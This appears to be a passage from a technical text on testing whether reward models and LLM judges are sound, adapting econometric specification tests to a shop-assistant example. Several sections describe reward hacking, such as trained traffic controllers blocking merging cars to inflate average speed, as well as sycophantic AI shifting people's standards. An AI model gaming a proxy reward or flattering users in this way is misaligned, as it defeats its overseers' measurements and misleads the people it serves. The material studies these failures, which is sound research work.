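Raw scores can rank versions incorrectly even when every residual is zero. Suppose the calibration function f has f(3) = 3.0, f(4) = 4.0 and f(5) = 4.2, so a fifth star adds little. One assistant gets four stars from every customer. Another gets five stars from 60% of customers and three from the rest. The second has the higher star average, 4.2 compared with 4.0, but its expected after-use rating is only 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.72, compared with 4.0 for the first. If the shop chose by average stars, it would release the worse assistant even though f is exactly right for both.

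Testing whether the reward puts three versions in the right order also gives little evidence about how it will work in training, which searches through many versions that nobody has rated. For training, the reward has to rank different answers to the same customer correctly.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation does not change when you add a constant to the scores or multiply them by a positive number, so it seems to avoid the problem of scale, and developers often report it for this reason. But a single correlation across all prompts can be high because some prompts get better answers than others.

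*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. Most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference) was between prompts. The reference scores came from an existing dataset rather than new human ratings, so the exact figures may not carry over to human judgments.

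Ties made the results worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied. It achieved 21% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer separately and 61% when it compared the answers in the same pairs directly. The shop's star ratings have only five values, so they probably have this problem too.

The second difficulty is that correlation depends on the policy. In the simulated tasks of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was positive, though not where it was high. The researchers measured each correlation over 30 runs of a model, once when less than 1% of training was complete and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained models but usually still clearly positive. Reward hacking was worst for the only proxy with a negative correlation.

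A very high correlation is encouraging, but it is hard to say how high is high enough. Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73.

The negative correlation came from a simulated highway where cars join from a side road. The true goal was mainly short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. Larger models learned to stop the cars they controlled from joining. This kept traffic on the main road fast and raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

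*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same kind of task and finds that speed and journey time do go together when cars drive as people usually do. Training on speed then produced driving that was worse than typical human driving by the true measure. The paper builds its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and the policy trained on it must end up with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition as

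J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref),

where J_r is the average true reward, π* is the best policy according to the proxy and π_ref is the base policy. In the shop, a good correlation under the old assistant is similarly weak evidence about the new one.

### When an error in the reward does no harm

If the shop rejects one of these null hypotheses, it still doesn't know whether the error did any damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors make no difference to training and that others speed it up.

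Their analysis concerns policy-gradient methods, the most common way to train language models on a reward. A model assigns each output a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case they analyse, the logit of output y grows at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and V is the current average reward. An output gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

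Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. The model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 29% and bad ones 70%, so the average reward V is about −0.46. The best answer's logit then grows at 0.01 × 1.46 = 0.015 and the mediocre answer's at 0.29 × 1.26 = 0.36, about 25 times as fast. The model settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time.

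Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward V falls to −0.98, and only the best answer is above it, so probability moves straight to that answer. This large error gives the mediocre answer the same reward as the bad ones, but the model reaches the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved has no upper limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero.

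A wrong score usually has no effect on training if it is still below the average at the start, because the output would have lost probability anyway (unless it was actually the best one). It also usually has no effect if the model almost never produces that output. But a high score for a bad answer can cause reward hacking, and even a middling score can slow training if the bad answer is common. A reward that ranks policies correctly can also make training slow. Dividing every reward by 100 preserves the ranking, for example, but makes basic policy-gradient training take 100 times as long.

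These proofs assume a simple model, a single prompt and exact gradients. The researchers also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of the true reward. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that are probably harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would work well, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. We can't yet reliably tell from a list of reward errors how much harm they will do.

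CogEvol's reward includes an error of this sort on purpose. It gives zero to any page that fails its interaction checks, however good the page looks. Of the 18 pages in the human comparison that got zero for this reason, the rater gave some credit to 13. The developers kept the rule because partial credit would teach the model to produce pages that don't work. A test of the residuals for such pages could reject the reward even though the developers might be right to keep it. In their manual checks, 6 of 24 pages were unusable before they changed the reward and 3 of 30 afterwards. The drop is encouraging, but with so few pages it could easily be chance.

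To find out whether customers are worse off, the shop has to compare after-use ratings between versions. Suppose the previous assistant averaged 3.85 and the new one averages 3.95. Its customers are happier, though not by as much as the predicted 4.10. The shop would reject the hypothesis that the mean residual is zero, but this would not be reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Customers could also be worse off when the residuals average zero, if the new assistant's stars fell and the after-use ratings fell by as much as the calibration function predicted.

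## The classical specification tests applied to a reward

The mean residual shows whether scores are too high on average, but not which features of the replies are responsible. If the shop suspects one feature, it can estimate how much that feature counts in immediate ratings and in later ones, then test whether the two estimates agree. Econometricians have had tests for such comparisons for decades, but the shop has to adapt them.

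### Two estimates of one weight

Suppose the shop suspects that customers overrate enthusiastic replies. For some requests, the assistant writes two replies, and the customer says which one served them better. The shop randomly assigns each customer to answer either immediately or thirty days after delivery. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group's answers, treating the reward of a reply as a weighted sum of its features. One feature, tone, is 1 for an enthusiastic reply and 0 for a plain one.

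The estimated tone weight is 0.40 (standard error 0.05) in the immediate group and 0.10 (standard error 0.13) in the later group. An enthusiastic reply is therefore preferred to an otherwise equal plain one about 60% of the time in the immediate group and 52.5% of the time in the later group. The later estimate is less precise because fewer people answered. If every pair contained one enthusiastic and one plain reply, these standard errors would correspond to about 1,700 immediate answers and 240 later ones.

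### Hausman's result

A Hausman test compares two estimators, b₀ and b₁. If the model is right, b₀ is *efficient*, which means that no other estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. If the model is wrong, b₀ is biased even in large samples, while b₁ is unaffected. Let V₀ and V₁ be the variances of b₀ and b₁, and let q = b₁ − b₀.

The two estimators normally use the same data, so their errors are correlated, and working out the variance of q could be messy. Hausman proves that if the model is right, the variance is simply

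V(q) = V₁ − V₀.

The proof is by contradiction. If the model is right, both estimators centre on the true value and q centres on zero. The analyst could therefore add any multiple of q to b₀ and still have an estimator that centres on the true value. The variance of b₀ + r·q is

V₀ + 2r·C + r²·V(q),

where C is the covariance between b₀ and q. If C were positive, a small negative r would bring this below V₀, and if C were negative, a small positive r would do the same. Either way the analyst would have beaten an estimator that nothing can beat, so C must be zero. Since b₁ = b₀ + q and the two parts are uncorrelated, V₁ = V₀ + V(q), which gives the result.

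The test statistic is

m = q² / (V₁ − V₀).

If the model is right, m follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. To test K weights together, the analyst replaces the variances with covariance matrices and computes m = q′(V₁ − V₀)⁻¹q, which has K degrees of freedom. The test detects a small difference more often when its standard error is smaller relative to it.

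The manual entry for *hausman*, a command in the statistics program Stata, compares two models of wages using 28,494 observations of 4,710 young women. The random-effects model assumes that each woman's unobserved traits are unrelated to her age, marital status and experience. The fixed-effects model doesn't need this assumption because it compares each woman only with herself in other years. The estimated return to a year of experience is about 4.4% in the random-effects model and about 3.9% in the fixed-effects model. The two models' weights on age, marital status and experience differ by 3.1, 0.6 and 6.4 standard errors, respectively. The joint statistic, which accounts for correlations between these differences, is 260 with three degrees of freedom, so the test firmly rejects the random-effects model.

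The shop could run the same test on repeat customers. If generous raters also tend to receive enthusiastic replies, a random-effects model will overstate the weight on tone. But if every customer overrates enthusiastic replies by the same amount, the random-effects and fixed-effects models will both include that error, and the test won't detect it.

### Why the shop should add the variances

For the immediate and later estimates, Hausman's formula gives a variance of 0.13² − 0.05² = 0.0144. The statistic is 0.30²/0.0144 = 6.25, with a p-value of about 0.012. This is wrong, because the two groups contain different customers and their errors are independent. The variance of a difference between independent estimates is the sum of their variances:

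m = 0.30² / (0.13² + 0.05²) = 0.09 / 0.0194 = 4.64.

The p-value is about 0.03, so the shop still rejects at the 5% level, but the evidence is weaker. If it subtracted variances every time, it would reject a sound reward about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Hausman's theorem is not at fault here, because the immediate estimate is not the efficient one. If the reward is sound, both groups' answers measure the same weight, and the best estimate uses all of them. It weights each group's estimate by the inverse of its variance:

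b_pooled = (0.40/0.0025 + 0.10/0.0169) / (1/0.0025 + 1/0.0169) = 0.361.

Its variance is 1/(1/0.0025 + 1/0.0169) = 0.00218. The shop can now compare the later estimate with the pooled one and subtract variances as Hausman does:

m = (0.10 − 0.361)² / (0.0169 − 0.00218) = 4.64.

The two methods always give the same statistic, because pooling multiplies the difference by V₁/(V₀ + V₁) and its variance by the square of that factor.

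If the same people answer both times, the right variance lies between the two formulas. Suppose that everyone in the later group also answered immediately and that both answers were equally noisy. The variance of the difference is then V₀ + V₁ − 2ρV₀, where ρ is the correlation between the random errors in a customer's two answers.

| Who answers later | Variance of the difference | Statistic | p-value |
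| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different customers | 0.0194 | 4.64 | 0.031 |
| Some of the same customers, ρ = 0.5 | 0.0169 | 5.33 | 0.021 |
| Some of the same customers, ρ = 1 | 0.0144 | 6.25 | 0.012 |

Subtraction is right only in the last row, where a customer's random errors are identical on both occasions. The shop can avoid choosing a formula by using the bootstrap, which means drawing customers at random with replacement, keeping each customer's answers together, refitting both models and repeating this many times. The spread of the differences gives the standard error.

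A common shortcut is to check whether one estimate lies outside the other's confidence interval. Hausman mentions an early suggestion of this kind by the econometrician Denis Sargan, and notes that the Hausman test gives shorter intervals when both estimates use the same data. The shop's later interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35, which excludes the immediate estimate of 0.40. But when the estimates come from separate groups, as they do here, the shortcut leaves out the error in the immediate estimate, and its false-alarm rate would be about 7%.

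Subtraction can also fail in software. The Stata manual warns against using the standard command when observations are weighted or clustered, because the estimator assumed to be efficient is then inefficient. Ratings from a shop's regular customers would be clustered. In one of the manual's examples, on health insurance choice, the subtraction produces a chi-squared statistic of −0.18, though a true chi-squared variable cannot be negative. The manual attributes this to weak data, with only 45 uninsured people in the sample, and says such results are fairly common. It recommends another command that estimates the variance of the difference directly.

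A rejection at p = 0.03 doesn't establish which weight the shop should use. If the shop uses the test to choose a weight, that weight's reported standard error is no longer reliable.

### When noise looks like a change in values

The 0.30 difference could also appear if customers valued tone equally on both occasions. In a choice model, the probability that a person picks option i is

P(i) = exp(α·β′xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α·β′xⱼ),

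where xᵢ lists the option's features, β holds the values that the person puts on them and α is the scale, which falls as the person's choices become noisier. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, stress that the data determine only the product αβ. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options, so the shop's 0.40 and 0.10 are both products of this kind.

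After thirty days, customers may have half forgotten the chat and answer more carelessly. If the noise in their answers has four times the standard deviation, α is a quarter as large, and a tone weight of 0.40 becomes 0.10 even though what they value hasn't changed. If customers instead answer more consistently after using the product, all the weights grow, which could hide a real fall in how much they value tone.

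The usual remedy is to compare ratios of weights, because α cancels. Suppose the model also has an accuracy feature with an immediate weight of 0.80. This feature is 1 if the reply describes the product correctly.

| | Immediate | Later, if only noise changed | Later, if tone counts for less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone weight | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy weight | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ratio of tone to accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

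A test on tone alone gives 4.64 in both of the later cases. Only the ratio separates them.

Ratios behave badly when the denominator is close to zero, so it is safer to multiply. If the ratios are equal, then

tone(immediate) × accuracy(later) − tone(later) × accuracy(immediate) = 0.

In the last column of the table, the difference is 0.40 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24. If the accuracy weights have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.14, and the errors in the four estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.125. The difference is therefore 1.92 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.054. The shop's test no longer rejects at the 5% level when it allows for a change in noise, because the result then depends on four estimated numbers instead of two. Allowing for the change still seems worthwhile, since there is little reason to expect answers given a month apart to be equally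 noisy.

With more features, the shop can use a procedure Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993. It fits one model to both groups, with the same values β but a separate scale for each group, and compares its fit with that of two models fitted separately, one per group. If the values are the same in both groups, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution. With K features, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the shared model has K + 1, so the test has K − 1 degrees of freedom and can't be run if tone is the only feature.

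Economists often divide each weight by the weight on price, which gives a willingness to pay. If an extra dollar on the recommended product's price lowers a reply's reward by 0.02, a tone weight of 0.40 is worth $20 to the customer. If price keeps the same weight later, a tone weight of 0.10 is worth $5.

The shop can use this remedy because it knows which answers came from which group. Hess and Rose argue that nobody can separate noise from values when both vary at random between people. Models that appear to do so fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. The shop should therefore not try to infer from choices alone which individual customers are careless and which don't mind about tone.

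Ratios also matter more for training, because rescaling all the weights together doesn't change which reply scores highest, while changing the ratio of tone to accuracy can. But a change in the ratio doesn't show which weight moved. For example, the ratio may fall because customers who have struggled with a badly described product care more about accuracy and just as much about tone.

### Several judges at once

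If the shop has more than two sources of judgment, such as experts or several AI judges, the Sargan–Hansen test extends the comparison to all of them. Sargan developed it in 1958 for regressions with instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the explanatory variable under study. An analyst with more instruments than necessary can use the test to check whether they all give the same estimate. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) gives the test k − m degrees of freedom for k instruments and m variables that need instruments.

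Lars Peter Hansen generalised the test in 1982 to any set of *moment conditions*, which are averages that should be zero at the true parameter values. The statistic, as in *SLIM* (2025), has the form

J = n·ḡ′Wḡ,

where n is the sample size, ḡ lists how far each average is from zero at the fitted parameter values, and W gives more weight to the averages that the data measure precisely. If all the conditions hold, J follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of conditions minus the number of parameters, because fitting each parameter uses up one condition.

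For a single tone weight and independent groups of judges, the condition for group j is that its estimate bⱼ centres on the common weight. The statistic becomes

J = Σⱼ (bⱼ − b̄)² / Vⱼ,

where b̄ is the pooled estimate. With the shop's two groups, J is 4.64 with one degree of freedom, the same as before. Now suppose that experts also compare pairs of replies and that their tone weight is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. The pooled estimate falls to 0.32 and J rises to 8.31. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.016.

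This rejection means that at least one group is measuring something else, but J doesn't show which. The experts and the later customers each contribute 3.0 to the total, while the immediate customers contribute only 2.3, even though their estimate differs from the other two. It contributes least because it is the most precise and pulls the pooled estimate towards itself. Leaving out one group at a time is more informative. Without the immediate customers, J falls to 0.09, so the experts and the later customers agree.

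The degrees of freedom show how much there is to test. With G groups and K weights, the shop has GK estimates and fits K common weights, which leaves K(G − 1) degrees of freedom. If each group also has its own noise level, the shop must fit another G − 1 scales, which leaves (K − 1)(G − 1). With three groups and five weights, there are 10 degrees of freedom in the first case and 8 in the second.

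Judges who give only yes-or-no verdicts provide less to test. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine several imperfect labels for each item and assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer and the item's observed features. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, so no numbers are left to test it: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and how often each of the three judges says yes when the true answer is yes and when it is no. With J judges, 2ᴶ − 2J − 2 numbers are left for testing, which is 6 for four judges and 20 for five.

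With four or more judges, an analyst can also estimate the quantity of interest from different subsets of at least three and test whether the estimates agree. Egami and Shin point out that agreement doesn't prove the judges' errors are independent. In one of their applications, they used labels from three language models to study whether accusations of wrongdoing in 1,412 online complaints affected how Chinese officials reported them. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark from expert labels in only 86% of resamples, though this was much better than the 15% to 57% from treating one model's labels as correct. With only three labels per complaint, the surplus was zero, so they could not have detected the problem by counting patterns.

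### Errors that all the judges share

Suppose the tone weights from all three groups were 0.3 too high. The pooled estimate would also be 0.3 too high, so each difference bⱼ − b̄ and J would stay the same. More data or more judges with the same bias would not reveal the error. A panel of AI judges that all favor an enthusiastic tone can therefore pass the test easily.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, writes judge j's score as

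t + c + eⱼ,

where t is the quality of the output, c an error common to all the judges and eⱼ that judge's own error. The covariance between any two judges' scores is then the variance of t plus the variance of c. The scores reveal the sum but not its parts, so strong agreement could mean good judges or a strong shared bias.

To separate the two, Sunkavalli adds outside reference scores, called anchors, which may contain some of the shared error. Two judges and two anchors are enough in principle, but only if a single common error accounts for all the shared mistakes. With three anchors, an overidentification test can check part of this assumption. In simulations with an extra error common to all the judges, the test rejected 6% of the time with 500 items, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate. It rejected 16% with 2,000 items and 99% with 10,000.

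Sunkavalli applied a simpler test to two panels of real judges, checking whether every pair of judges in a panel had the same covariance. The test rejected equal covariance both for three people who rated 431 stories and for six AI judges, from six providers, that scored 499 answers. These rejections are not clear evidence of bias because, as with the tone weights, judges can fail to match when they use their scales differently. The model assumes that judges' scores respond equally strongly to correctness, but the AI judges' response strengths ranged from 0.32 to 0.87.

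Choosing varied judges helps to some extent. If models from the same family share an error, their scores will covary more with each other than with those of other families, and Sunkavalli uses this excess covariance to estimate the family's error and remove it. However, a prompt given to every judge can cause an error that they all share, and comparing the judges with each other cannot reveal it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

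When it is in doubt whether two judges make independent errors, Egami and Shin recommend checking directly against a sample of trusted human judgments. Suppose two AI judges each approve 20% of the replies that customers later found unhelpful. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 4% of those replies. If both approve the same 12%, they share a source of error, or some bad replies are harder to recognise. The analyst can reduce the effect of difficulty by comparing replies that are similarly hard to judge.

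### Tests that use only the training data

A developer with no later judgments can still test whether the reward model fits the ratings it learned from. According to the manual for RATS, a statistics program from Estima, such a test requires a model with more assumptions than are needed to estimate its coefficients. If the shop regresses star ratings on tone by ordinary least squares, the residuals will be uncorrelated with tone by construction, so checking that correlation can't reveal whether the tone weight is too high.

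**Ramsey's RESET**, published in 1969, checks for curvature that a linear model has missed. The shop predicts star ratings from a weighted sum of features, adds the squares and cubes of the predictions as extra variables, and refits the regression. If the extra variables improve the fit by more than chance would, the test rejects the linear model. This might happen, for example, if accuracy mattered much more in replies that were already good in other ways.

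**White's information matrix test** (1982) compares two estimates of how much information the data contain about a model's parameters. If the model is correctly specified, the two should agree apart from chance. In a Bradley–Terry model, let y be 1 if the first reply wins and 0 if it loses, let p be the predicted probability that it wins, and let d be the difference between the replies on some feature. One estimate averages d²(y − p)² and the other averages d²p(1 − p). Suppose d is 1 and the model predicts that the first reply wins 90% of the time, but it wins only 80% of the time. The first average is then 0.17 and the second is 0.09, which suggests that the model is overconfident. The test tends to perform poorly in small samples.

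The Bradley–Terry model also makes predictions about sets of three replies. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. Suppose the shop has 500 comparisons of each pair and A beats C in only 55%. The discrepancy in log-odds is 0.61, with a standard error of 0.16, so the shop should reject the model. In general, N replies have N(N − 1)/2 pairs but only N − 1 differences in reward to estimate, which leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 restrictions to test. With only two options there are no restrictions to test, which is why comparisons alone could not expose the error in the first section's example, where evaluators overlooked the value of type B actions and the fitted reward ranked type A higher.

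All these tests compare the form of the data with the form the model assumes, so they can detect some feedback-model errors, but not an error that is present in every training label and fits the assumed form. Suppose the right weights are 0.10 for tone and 0.80 for accuracy, but customers who answer immediately always give tone an extra 0.30. Their answers then follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with weights of 0.40 and 0.80. In large samples, the information matrix test and the test on sets of three will each reject 5% of the time, as they should for a correct model. RESET has the same limitation if customers add a fixed fraction of a star for enthusiasm.

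A rejection can even prompt the shop to make the wrong fix. If customers give extra credit for enthusiasm only when a reply already looks good, RESET may reject the reward model because of the resulting curvature. The obvious fix is a more flexible model, but it would fit the ratings better by reproducing the undeserved credit more accurately.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the training data can contain no evidence of such an error. They study a common correction for AI judges' bias toward elaborate answers. The analyst gives each answer i its own quality θᵢ, adds a coefficient c for elaboration xᵢ, and fits both to the judge's pairwise choices. But the predicted choices depend only on the sum θᵢ + c·xᵢ. Suppose this sum is 2 for an elaborate answer (x = 1) and 1 for a plain one (x = 0). The qualities could be 2 and 1 with no bias, or both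 1 with a bias of 1, and the predicted choices would be the same.

The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real judges' choices. The best fit the model could achieve was the same for every possible value of c, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. When software reports a single estimate of the bias, it gets that estimate by assuming in advance that quality and elaboration are unrelated. If better answers also tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes real quality. In the researchers' simulations, the correction began to do more harm than good when the correlation between quality and elaboration reached a value between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

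The shop's model differs because replies share the same few features instead of each having its own free quality. The data can therefore determine the tone weight, but not how much of that weight enthusiasm deserves.

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to present the same content in two styles. The two versions are assumed to be equal in quality, so any preference between them must come from style. In their test, this made the log-likelihood vary by 172.7 across values of the bias, where previously it had not varied at all. A value can be excluded at the 5% level if its log-likelihood is 1.92 below that of the best fit. The second solution is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten trusted labels, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, though these were not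 independent and the researchers put the upper limit on its error rate at 6%.

The shop could have its assistant write each recommendation in both a plain and an enthusiastic tone. This would better isolate the effect of tone on immediate choices, but treating the whole effect as bias assumes enthusiasm never helps anyone, and an encouraging reply might serve a nervous first-time buyer better. If the shop also asks customers to compare the two versions after thirty days, it can estimate how much of the preference for enthusiasm lasts.

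## The assumptions that let a gap be blamed on the reward

A test can show that early and late ratings disagree without showing which is wrong. Suppose the shop asks customers twice whether the assistant gave them good advice. At the end of the chat, 82% say yes. Thirty days after delivery, 70% of a random sample of 400 customers say yes. The first share is the proxy reward and the second is the held-out judgment. Both are shares of chats, so the shop can subtract the second from the first to get a gap of 0.12.

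### One equation with two unknowns

Let θ be the share of chats in which the advice really was good. Write b_R for the proxy's bias and b_Y for the judgment's bias. Then

gap = (θ + b_R) − (θ + b_Y) = b_R − b_Y.

The proxy may be 0.12 too high and the later judgment accurate, or the proxy may be accurate and the later customers 0.12 too harsh. It's also possible that both are too high, the proxy by 0.20 and the customers' ratings by 0.08. Surveying 40,000 customers would measure the 0.12 gap more precisely, but it wouldn't help the shop choose between these explanations.

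*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats any human label as a mixture of the property of interest and cognitive, contextual and social influences on the person who gives it.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a stronger result about yes-or-no labels from language models, and the same algebra applies to people. Without some limit on the judges' errors, we can learn nothing about θ from the labels, because the judges might say yes 70% of the time whether the advice was good or bad. Assuming that good advice gets a yes at least as often as bad advice doesn't help, since equal rates satisfy that assumption too.

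Calibration changes the second unknown but doesn't remove it. If the earlier assistant's customers were too strict by a constant amount, the calibration function includes that strictness, so it cancels out of the residuals. A mean residual of −0.15 stars could still mean either that the chat ratings have become a worse guide or that customers have become stricter since calibration.

The judgment's bias can also change when the judges don't. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the share of outputs that people approve as

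r = sθ + α(1 − θ),

where s is the share of good outputs they approve and α is the share of bad outputs they approve by mistake. Suppose s is 0.9 and α is 0.2. If 80% of the advice is good, customers approve 76% of it, which is 0.04 too low. If only 40% is good, they approve 48%, which is 0.08 too high. The same customers are too harsh on a good assistant and too generous to a bad one.

### The judgment is right on average

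If the later judges are too strict, the gap widens and the shop may reject a sound reward. If they are too lenient, the gap narrows and may hide a bad one.

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) examines a cooking and DIY assistant on Amazon's Alexa. Three annotators read 100 conversations and rated them from the user's perspective, averaging 2.7 out of 5. The researchers compare this with an average of 3.4 from users, which probably overstates the difference because 3.4 matches the average for all the rated conversations. The 100 conversations included 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5, so their average user rating was 3.0 by design. On the same conversations, the annotators were therefore about 0.3 points stricter than users, which is twice the shop's shortfall of 0.15 stars.

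When ratings were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with users only 61% of the time. High agreement shows that annotators share a standard, but it may not be the one the developer cares about.

Code reviewers also seem to apply a stricter standard to changes written by AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with code-review experience how likely they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% said they would be likely or very likely to accept the change if a human had written it, compared with 19.7% if an AI had. For documentation, the shares were 85.4% and 66.9%.

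If passing the checks is the proxy and acceptance is the held-out judgment, the gap for refactoring is 33 points wider when the author is an AI. Some of this difference may be prejudice, and some may be a reasonable belief that AI-written code has more faults that tests miss, in which case the gap comes partly from the proxy. The survey measured what people said they would do, and it can't separate these explanations. The AI question also always came second and mentioned human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

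Another check, besides hiding the author, is to look for judges who contradict themselves, but removing them can change the results a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data. Mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent annotators' answers weren't noise that averaged out. But the annotators who remain aren't necessarily right. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer wants advice that people can act on.

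### The judgment's errors are unrelated to the proxy's

Suppose the later judgment repeats a fraction k of the proxy's bias and is otherwise accurate. Then b_Y = k·b_R, and

gap = (1 − k)·b_R.

If customers keep half of the false confidence that the chat gave them, k is 0.5, and a proxy that is 0.24 too high produces a gap of only 0.12. If they keep all of it, the gap disappears. When the proxy is sound, b_R is zero, so the gap is zero whatever k is. Errors of this kind therefore reduce the test's power without causing false alarms. k can also be negative, because customers who feel cheated may rate the advice lower than it deserves, which exaggerates the gap.

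A second review of the same material may repeat many of the errors in the first. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also warn that annotators can all make the same mistakes, for instance when their instructions lead them to prefer evasive answers.

The shop can estimate k from chats where the product data prove that the assistant gave bad advice. If 60% of the customers in these chats called the advice good at the end of the chat and 30% still did after thirty days, k is 0.5 for this kind of error. k may differ for errors that the product data cannot reveal.

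### The system has not influenced the judgment

Using an assistant can change the standard by which people judge it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to a control group with no AI or to discuss personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others.

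The researchers suggest that effortless affirmation makes people expect more of human company. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and personal advice is very different from advice about blenders. If something similar happened in the shop, though, the direction of the error would depend on what customers were asked to judge. Customers who compared the assistant with a human salesperson would rate it too highly, which would shrink the gap. If the same customers later judged a plainer version of the assistant, they might rate it too low, which would widen the gap.

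To detect influence, the shop needs to know how people would have judged without the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as a departure from how a person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing. The shop could give some customers, chosen at random, a plain product list instead of the assistant, then have both groups rate the same transcripts of other people's chats. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, using the assistant has changed the standard.

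### The person's preferences have not changed

People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Answers to harder comparisons changed more often.

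Random changes in answers alone can create a gap. If the shop's customers reversed their yes-or-no answers at random 20% of the time, an initial share of 82% would fall to 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 69%, a gap of 0.13 even if every original answer was right. With 6% of answers reversed, the gap would be 0.04. Random reversals pull the share towards 50%, so they don't cancel out, as errors in the middle of a star scale might.

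Real changes in preference can move the gap in either direction. A customer who takes up baking after buying a mixer may come to appreciate it even if it seemed excessive at the time, while one who starts eating out more may resent the expense.

Repeating questions helps separate noise from change. Keswani and colleagues showed participants the same six comparisons twice in every session. Disagreement within a session is mostly noise, so extra disagreement between sessions suggests something has changed. They also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and these models agreed less as the time between sessions grew.

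In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". This filter gives cleaner data, but a specification test that used it might miss small biases, which matter most when two responses are close.

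### The judged outputs represent all outputs

The example has assumed so far that all 400 sampled customers reply. In practice many won't, and the ones who do may be unusual. Users rated only 16.7% of the 30,000 conversations that Ferreira and colleagues analysed, and the ratings clustered at 1 and 5.

Suppose 82% of customers are still happy after thirty days, but unhappy customers are twice as likely to answer the survey. The share of happy customers among those who answer is then 0.82/(0.82 + 2 × 0.18), or 69%. This would also produce a gap of 0.13 with no fault in the proxy. If unhappy customers were less likely to answer, the measured gap would be too small.

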